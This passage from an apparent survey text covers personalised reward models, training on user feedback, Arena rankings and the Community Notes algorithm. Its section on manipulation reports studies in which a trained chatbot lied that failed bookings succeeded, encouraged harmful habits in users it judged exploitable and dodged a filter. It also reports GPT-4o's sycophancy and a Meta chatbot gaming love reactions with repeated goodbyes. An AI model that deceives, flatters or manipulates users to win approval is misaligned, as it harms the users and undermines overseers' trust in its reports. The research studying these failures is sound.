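The population average counts as much as five of the user's own choices, because the squared error is 0.04 for the pooled estimate and 0.20 for a single choice. After five choices, combining the two sources gives a typical error of 14 points, compared with 20 for either alone. The average should get more weight if people are more alike, and if everyone had the same taste, the developer should ignore the individual's record completely.

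This example has only one number to learn per user, but an ordinary reward model has millions or billions of parameters. The amount of data per person also varies. The 40 workers in the filtered Reddit summary data made about 2,000 training comparisons each, while the median participant in PRISM made 19. Most methods for individual reward models therefore learn nearly everything from the pooled data and only a few numbers from each user.

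### Weights on shared components

A common way to do this is to write the score for user u as

r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y).

Here φ(x,y) is a short list of numbers describing the answer, and w_u contains one user's weights. The developer learns φ from everyone's choices, so if the list has 20 entries, a new user adds only 20 unknown numbers.

Suppose there are two components, brevity and detail, and a new user starts with weights 0.5 and 1. She makes three choices. For each, the table shows how the chosen answer differed from the rejected one, and the probability the reward model gave to her choice before and after one update.

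| Choice | Difference in brevity | Difference in detail | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 50% | 86% |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 38% | 65% |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | 82% | 51% |

The first gap is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, which gives a probability of 50%. The update follows the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss. It multiplies each row of differences by one minus the probability of that choice, adds up the rows, and moves the weights by some fraction of the total. The multipliers are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.18, so the least expected choice counts most. The totals are

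- brevity: 0.50 × 2 + 0.62 × 1 − 0.18 × 1 = 1.44
- detail: −0.50 × 1 − 0.62 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 = −0.76.

With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 1.22 for brevity and 0.62 for detail. Based on three choices, the reward model now represents brevity as about twice as important to her as detail.

Repeating the update many times would make things worse. Weights in the ratio 3 to 2 give all three chosen answers the higher score, so increasing the weights in that ratio always reduces the loss. The reward model would become almost certain about every new pair, even though one careless click could have changed the ratio.

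Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, address this by choosing starting weights that need only a few updates. They split each training user's choices into two parts, update the weights on the first part, and test the updated weights on the second. They then adjust the shared starting weights and the components to improve the test results. Users whose choices are harder to predict count for more in this adjustment, since otherwise the starting weights would mostly suit people with common tastes.

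*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents a method that can learn the components only if several people judge the same prompts. PRISM participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so the researchers couldn't use that dataset in its original form. They also tested the method on language models playing the role of users.

### User vectors and written profiles

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace the step-by-step update with a second network, called an encoder. It reads a few of a user's past choices and produces a probability distribution over a vector z, which represents her tastes. The reward model then scores an answer using both the text and z. The two networks train together to maximise

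E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed starting distribution. The first term is higher when z helps to predict the user's other choices. The second keeps z close to the starting distribution unless her choices give a reason to move it, much as the population average did in the weighted estimate above.

When one language model is trained on many users' individual scores, some users can count more than others, because comparisons don't fix the scale of the scores. One user's scores might run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50, and training would then mostly follow the second user. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the probability that the user would prefer the answer to other answers in the data. This is close to the percentile rank behind the Borda score, but calculated for one person. It puts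 everyone on the same scale but again ignores how strongly they feel.

The encoder also outputs an uncertainty estimate for z, so a developer can ask the user about the pairs that would reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many answers.

A developer can also describe the user in words. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) puts a written persona in the prompt of the model that judges the answers. A user can read and correct a written profile, unlike a vector, but the profile helps only if the judging model correctly infers from it which answers the user would prefer.

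### Gains with simulated and real users

Poddar and colleagues reported large gains from modeling individual users on a dataset of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated two users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest answer. With a small GPT-2 model, the pooled reward model correctly predicted 49.8% of their choices and the individual reward model 74.7%. With four simulated users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. A model that predicted a distribution of scores without identifying the user did no better than the pooled model.

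The researchers removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed, which makes the gain look much larger than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose two equally common types of user disagree on 20% of pairs. A pooled model can be right on at most 90% of all pairs, so a perfect individual model would add 10 points. If the test contains only the pairs on which the two types disagree, the pooled model scores 50%, and a perfect individual model would add 50 points.

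*PRISM-X*, by Kirk and colleagues, is a much better guide to what real users gain. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM ratings, about 46 per person. One version used ordinary DPO on the pooled data. The other also learned a vector for each participant, built from shared components, and placed it at the start of the prompt. Part of its loss used a generic vector instead of the user's own, so the model could still serve people it had no data about. When participants returned for the later study, they talked to both versions, the original Llama model, and one with a written description of the user in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

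| Study | Users | Measure | Pooled | Separate or individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, two types | Simulated | Choices predicted | 49.8% | 74.7% |
| Poddar and colleagues, four types | Simulated | Choices predicted | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | Simulated | Choices predicted | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | 21 real workers | Choices predicted | 52.1% | 53.2% and 52.7% |
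| Kirk and colleagues | 530 real users | First choice among four models | 28.5% | 31.8% |

Only the last row gives results for the answers of a trained language model. In the other studies, the researchers either tested only the reward model or trained on its scores only in robot simulations, so we don't know how much of the gain would have remained after RLHF on text.

In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the individually trained model 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points higher, so pooled training achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. The 1.5-point difference between the individual and pooled models was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each of the two first after a full conversation was not. Participants would have paid 10 cents a week more for the individual model than for the pooled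 one.

Several things could explain the small difference. Forty-six ratings may be too few to learn much about a person, especially when the ratings are inconsistent. Tastes could also have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training already personalises to some extent, because people with different tastes ask different questions and the model learns what people who ask a given kind of question like. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and more data per user would help with only some of them.

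Giving the model a written profile of the user worked worse than no personalisation. Participants chose the model with profiles first in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the original Llama. Much of the difference came from the shorter answers the model gave with profiles, so the result is better evidence about how a small model reacts to a profile than about profiles in general.

### Who should judge a personalised answer

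Newer benchmarks test whether a reward model can identify which of two good answers suits a particular person. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), human annotators first checked that both answers in each pair were accurate, relevant and helpful, so that general quality wouldn't decide the result. The best reward model was less than 76% accurate in every subject area.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of personalised answers. The models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, about the same as the strongest AI judges' scores did. But the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and they were rating answers meant for somebody else. The low correlation could mean that the reward models are poor or that outsiders don't know what the user wants, and we would need the user's own judgment to tell which.

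Many researchers use simulated users to avoid the cost of asking real people. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. Averaged over all participants, the simulation's estimates of the four models' strengths had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those from real people. The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they picked the same favourite as the real person 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also resembled one another more than real participants did, and a model's position on the screen influenced them more.

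When GPT-4o ranked the models from the real conversations instead, it put the pooled model ahead of the individual one, whereas the participants had put the individual model ahead. The error is not large, because the true difference was small, but most studies of individual reward models rely on simulated users for this same comparison. A simulated experiment can show that a method recovers differences between users when they exist, but not how large those differences are in real people, because the researchers chose the simulated differences or a language model made them up.

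### When approval rewards manipulation

An individual reward model learns what one person approves of, which may include flattery or advice that harms her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied an extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

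Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, a tool failed and users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, which users couldn't check. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage destructive habits in users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the personal conversations exploitable, meaning that those users would reward harmful encouragement. The prompt included background on each user, which suggested that the exploitable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the harmful habits of the 2% and gave normal advice to nearly everyone else. The researchers report that the effect occurred even when the background didn't describe the exploitable users as gullible.

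Pooling would normally prevent this. If 2% of people prefer a harmful answer, 98% prefer a sensible one, and nothing in the prompt shows which group the user belongs to, the harmful answer's score is lower by log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. If the prompt reveals that the user is one of the 2%, the same training data support a high score for the harmful answer. A chatbot that knew which students were poor could learn in the same way to tell them about the Pell Grant. The ratings don't show whether the chatbot has served a minority well or exploited it.

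Paid annotators offer some protection because the language model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can then exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share, such as a preference for confident prose.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the model's results on standard safety tests but made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contained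 none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

### How far the simulation carries over

No real person took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues explain that repeated training on real users would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically difficult. They argue that the result requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. But the model must also be able to recognise those users, and real conversations may give weaker clues than a written character description.

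*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the same environments and found that safety training could increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment was designed. It also reports that the model producing the simulated ratings saw a note on what the user wanted, for example that he wanted to drink and was looking for a reason to justify it. A simulated user who approves of bad advice is following such a note. The experiments therefore show what happens when a model is trained on such approval, but not how many people would give it or whether they would withdraw it the next day.

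Evidence from real preference data is less alarming. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers and to judge whether agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's early data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points for Arena users and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Much of this preference for agreeable answers came from cases where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate.

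Some cases are more worrying than the averages. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the difference rose to 23.4 points among Arena users, but it was −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. Arena users may have liked agreement more because they were judging replies to their own messages, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models compared. If judging replies to their own messages is the reason, an individual reward model trained on a user's ratings of her own conversations would reward flattery more than one trained on paid annotators' choices.

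Telling a model about the user can increase flattery without any new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile before messages designed to invite agreement, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. A conversation with a different persona also increased agreement, so part of the effect didn't depend on the profile matching the user. A long neutral text slightly reduced agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links profiles from a chatbot's memory to more agreement, but reports no increase in GPT 5.1.

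*PRISM-X* doesn't show whether individual training increases sycophancy more than pooled training does. Kirk and colleagues measured the rise in sycophancy by comparing the two fine-tuned models, as a group, with the two models that had neither kind of training.

One proposed safeguard is to limit how finely a system can adapt to its users. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small, partly to avoid reinforcing people's biases and creating echo chambers. With four models of equal weight, each has to represent a quarter of the population. The 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues made exploitable could not have a model of their own, and neither could an equally small group with an unusual but legitimate need.

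## User feedback in deployed products

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it had trained partly on the approval of real users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. A product can collect far more reactions than any study, and they come from people asking their own questions. But only some users react, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to the quality of an answer.

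### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

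The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users chose whether to rate, and each rating applied to one reply in the user's own conversation. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither account gives the share who rate replies. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may click it when a reply is correct or when it agrees with them.

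OpenAI is certain that the new model was sycophantic, that the update included the new signal, and that its checks before release missed the problem. It is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It believes these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely made the shift worse. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. There it also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so it isn't clear how the new signal differed from earlier practice.

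Harmless-looking changes could combine in this way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and three changes each move the total by 0.4 towards flattery. With β = 5 and a base model that gives both replies equally often, the trained model is candid 99% of the time with none of the changes, 95% with one, 73% with two and 27% with all three.

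Before release, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. In these tests, it looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

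The A/B test partly measured the same kind of user reaction that training had rewarded. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, training increases flattery, and the increase looks like an improvement in the test. To find out how much the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and measure the sycophancy of both versions. Neither account reports such a test, so the episode is good evidence that user approval can fail to reveal sycophancy, but weaker evidence that training on approval caused it.

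After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce changes more clearly. In its first account, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

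### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions. They used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight training gave the predicted reactions. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments.

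About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The other 999 count as negative examples, although most of them show only that the user didn't click. If only 2% of users ever left hearts, and did so on 5% of the replies they received, the overall rate would match the observed 0.1%, and the other 98% of users would have no influence on what the reward model learns to favour. Han and colleagues report that hearts were most common in conversations about emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Users often gave one to end a conversation warmly.

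The reward model learned from a million replies in separate conversations, not from users' comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. To test this approach, the researchers took Anthropic's early helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. This supports the method, but a worker had judged every reply in that dataset. In Meta's own data, a missing heart may reflect the user or the occasion more than the reply.

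The reward model predicted love reactions well, with an AUC of 0.85 on new conversations. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those ten directly to earn love reactions, so the correlation doesn't show what happens when a chatbot is trained to do so.

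Han and colleagues ran a live test that randomly assigned users to the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
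| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. Meta assigned users at random and trained the versions identically apart from the love reward, so that reward must have caused any difference beyond chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 0.7% to 19%, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Because one user can send many prompts, the true uncertainty is larger and the interval might include zero. The uncertainty would have to be much larger still to cast doubt on the 28% increase.

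The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Differences between scores are more informative. If the scores are well calibrated, the gap of 0.25 between the original version and the most heavily trained one means that annotators would prefer the original's answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer the original's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

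Training also made the chatbot end conversations too early. In the data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because they came at the end of pleasant conversations. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

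The goodbyes are the most obvious example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. But they probably account for little of the increase in hearts. If an extra "bye" doubles a reply's chance of a heart, raising its frequency from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. More of the gain presumably came from the chatbot's tone becoming noticeably more cheerful. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. We can't tell from the number of hearts whether users enjoyed these conversations more or clicked the heart more readily in response to affectionate language.

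Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with users coming back. A user whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who like a chatbot are more likely to leave hearts and to return, so getting users to leave more hearts might not bring more of them back. The live test could have checked this by comparing retention between the three groups, but the published results cover only reactions and the content of replies. The researchers warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction faces the same difficulty.

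### What an Arena score measures

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks chatbots using visitors' votes between pairs of unlabelled replies. In January 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries (LMArena, 2026). Users choose what to ask, and they usually judge a reply soon after reading it, before they can know whether its advice worked.

The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one strength per chatbot instead of one score per answer. Arena publishes these strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. As with any pooled Bradley-Terry fit, the order can depend on the mix of opponents, which Arena doesn't keep even. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, says the calculation reweights the votes to correct for this.

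Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate what a chatbot says from how it presents it. They added style to the model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

Here β_A and β_B are the chatbots' strengths. The vector z contains the differences between the two replies in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ contains the weight of each. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500.

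Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a log-odds advantage of 0.4, and the greater length of A's replies contributes +0.5 to the log-odds. A's strength is then 0.1 lower than B's, and the model predicts that A would win only about 48% of votes if the replies were equally long. In the real data, length was by far the most important style feature. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

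LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Length still mattered, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers.

These corrections can remove too much. If a longer reply wins because it includes a necessary explanation, the regression would count part of its substance as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. Such a trial could test whether voters prefer a long or a short version of the same reply when both contain the same facts. Even if voters favoured length itself, that would still be a preference. The corrected score estimates how people would vote if the replies looked alike, rather than how they actually vote.

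In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared the overall ranking with a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between the individual rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users.

The data are too thin to support that conclusion. These users averaged about 59 prompts each, spread over 20 chatbots, so each chatbot had about six votes per user. If a user had no preference between a chatbot and its opponents, its win rate over six votes would typically be 20 percentage points away from 50%. Individual rankings would therefore look very different even if everyone had the same tastes. The same votes produced both 0.04 and 0.43, which also suggests that the method matters a great deal. Elo starts all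 chatbots at the same rating and moves them gradually, which dampens the noise, while a Bradley-Terry fit can give extreme values to a chatbot that won or lost all its few votes.

### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on Arena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users then noticed the public version of Llama 4 lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reports that its replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Neowin reports that the unmodified model ranked below months-old rivals when LMArena added it, and that a Meta executive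 denied manipulating benchmark scores.

The experimental model fell in the ranking when Arena corrected for style and tone, so part of its success probably came from presentation. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, so their ranks alone don't show how much each difference mattered.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. A company could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

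Reporting only the highest of several scores can inflate the result by chance. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference by chance is unsurprising. With 27 identical copies and the same margins, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated testing versions that differed in quality. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

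The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. By their own calculation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests between equal models, and would disappear as new votes came in. They pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, and said that any company could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for. They also promised that if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

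Fresh votes correct for luck but not for choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters, because that version really does win more votes. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena's operators think this kind of selection is useful because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it does depends on how well Arena votes measure what people need elsewhere. LMArena first replied that it publishes scores only for released models. Willison objected that this didn't address the incentive to test dozens of versions and keep the low scores private.

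As of April 2026, Arena's policy still allowed private testing of several versions. A score based on private votes stayed preliminary until enough new votes arrived. A company that previewed a model on Arena before its public release also had to confirm in writing that the previewed and released models were identical. This requirement directly addressed the problem with Llama 4.

### Arena votes as training data

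Arena's votes can also influence models directly. In an older experiment, reported in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested which reward models would produce chatbots that voters liked. They used nine reward models to choose between answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices with DPO. They entered the trained models on Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

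The original model scored 1,178 and the best trained copy 1,216, which means the copy would win about 55% of contests between them. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The best predictor of a reward model's success was how often it matched voters' choices between individual pairs of answers. Its accuracy in ranking whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the outcome. DPO uses the reward model to choose between individual answers, so errors that cancel out in a ranking of chatbots can still spoil the training data.

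The same tests show how much length influences votes. On difficult prompts, a baseline that judges answers by length agreed with Arena voters 59.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the best dedicated reward model. On questions whose answers a program could check, the length baseline was right only 46% of the time.

Singh and colleagues measured what a company could gain by training on Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure the effect on human votes. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%.

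Public statements from 2026 confirm that companies use such feedback. LMArena said in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI drew on its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", and that it earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies. Under its April policy, it shares conversations with the makers of unreleased models to help improve those models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub allows for user feedback in the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of these statements discloses how much weight user reactions carry in training, or whether a company tested the same model without them.

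Arena has also begun to rank models by what users do. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, that uses signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. One score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the score in September to count every turn it could judge.

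Arena's ordinary votes also needed new corrections after March 2026, when it began turning 10% of its one-model conversations into contests between two models. Votes in these contests favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had already been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from most of the affected rankings. It could detect them because it had recorded where each reply appeared and which model the user had talked to before. Public forum data lack this kind of information.

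### How Community Notes discounts one-sided support

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, models each person who rates a note. Contributors write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and others rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly if it has enough support from people who usually disagree.

The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

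rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient this user is. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. The predicted rating goes up when they have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. In the version that *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced, a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or less. Notes in between need more ratings.

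The algorithm learns users' viewpoints from patterns in their ratings, without being told which side anyone is on. It chooses all the numbers together to make the squared prediction errors small. For example, suppose it has already learned from other notes that three raters have a viewpoint of +1 and one has −1. Let μ be 0.2, let all four raters be equally lenient (i_u = 0), and count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

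| Rater | Viewpoint | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Both notes have three helpful ratings out of four, so a vote total would treat them as equal. For note P, the best fit satisfies

- 0.2 + i + f = 1 for the first three raters
- 0.2 + i − f = 0 for Dev.

This gives i = 0.30 and f = 0.50. For note Q, the ratings from the first side average 0.67 and Dev's is 1, which gives i = 0.63 and f = −0.17. Note Q passes the threshold of 0.40 and note P doesn't.

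The algorithm also adds a penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives its strength as 0.15 for intercepts such as i_n and 0.03 for viewpoint factors. If we add 0.15·i² + 0.03·f² to each note's squared errors, the results become 0.29 for P and 0.60 for Q. The penalties matter more when there are few ratings. If only Ana had rated a note, and she had called it helpful, the fit would give i = 0.13 and f = 0.65. Because the penalty is smaller for viewpoint factors, the algorithm attributes most of her support to her viewpoint until people on the other side agree.

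In this example, μ + i_n is the average of the two sides' ratings, with each side weighted equally regardless of how many raters it has. Without the penalties, it is 0.50 for P and 0.83 for Q. These are the predicted ratings from someone exactly in the middle, who may not exist. The algorithm learns each rater's viewpoint to remove its effect from the crowd's score, whereas an individual reward model would use it to give Ana and Dev different answers.

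Giving each side equal weight makes Dev very influential. If he changed his rating of note P to helpful, i would rise by 0.50, while a change by Ana would move it by only 0.17. A group that wanted to publish one-sided notes could therefore gain a lot by rating other notes so that some of its members looked like Dev. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which examines coordinated manipulation, lists several defences X has added to the basic algorithm, including detecting groups of accounts that rate together and waiting for more ratings before a note's status becomes final.

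X represents each viewpoint with a single number to avoid overfitting, though *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X expects to use more as its data grow. With one number, the algorithm can correct for only one line of disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters on each side of that line find a note helpful and 30% don't, because the two groups live in different countries. The fit gives f = 0 and, ignoring the penalties, i = 0.50. X publishes the note over the objections of the 30%, as it would in an ordinary majority vote.

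The evidence on how well the algorithm works is encouraging but limited. *Birdwatch* reports that, of the algorithms considered, this one was the best at selecting both notes that informed readers and notes that a broad range of people found helpful. The second result is less surprising because the algorithm selects for something close to broad support. The first is better evidence that agreement across sides identifies useful notes. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that the code and ratings are public, so outsiders can check the algorithm's decisions.

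However, agreement isn't the same as accuracy. If note P is true but Dev's side doesn't want to hear it, the algorithm withholds it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that notes below the threshold stay hidden from the public. Comparing posts that have public notes with posts that don't wouldn't show what the notes achieve, because posts get a public note only when people on both sides find one helpful, and such posts may have spread differently anyway. To measure the effect, X could withhold a random sample of the notes that pass the threshold, then compare those posts with the ones whose notes were shown.

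## Which preferences a training target ought to represent

X shows a Community Note only when people with opposing views find it helpful. Someone had to decide that this kind of agreement matters more than a simple majority, and that decision couldn't be derived from the ratings. Developers of reward models likewise have to choose what the score should represent, even after they measure how people vote, how consistent those votes are and how much people disagree.

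### Shared decisions and separate answers

People who disagree about which patient should get a hospital's only available kidney need a way to reach a single decision, but two people who ask a chatbot for a poem can get different poems. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare the choice between one AI system and several to choosing a restaurant, where a group with strong disagreements may do better to split up. But they also argue that splitting can divide people needlessly, that a government may want one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict.

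Suppose a third of readers want a funny poem, a third want a sad one and a third want a surreal one. Each reader values a poem of their favourite kind at 10, the other two kinds at 0, and a plain, inoffensive poem at 3.

| Training target | What the model writes | Average utility | Utility of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility from one poem | Funny, sad or surreal | 3.3 | 0 |
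| Highest Borda score | Plain | 3 | 3 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Each of the three distinctive poems a third of the time | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Each reader's own preference | The reader's favourite kind | 10 | 10 |

The plain poem gets the highest Borda score because two-thirds of readers prefer it to any one of the others. But the choice between the first three targets matters much less here than whether every reader has to get the same poem.

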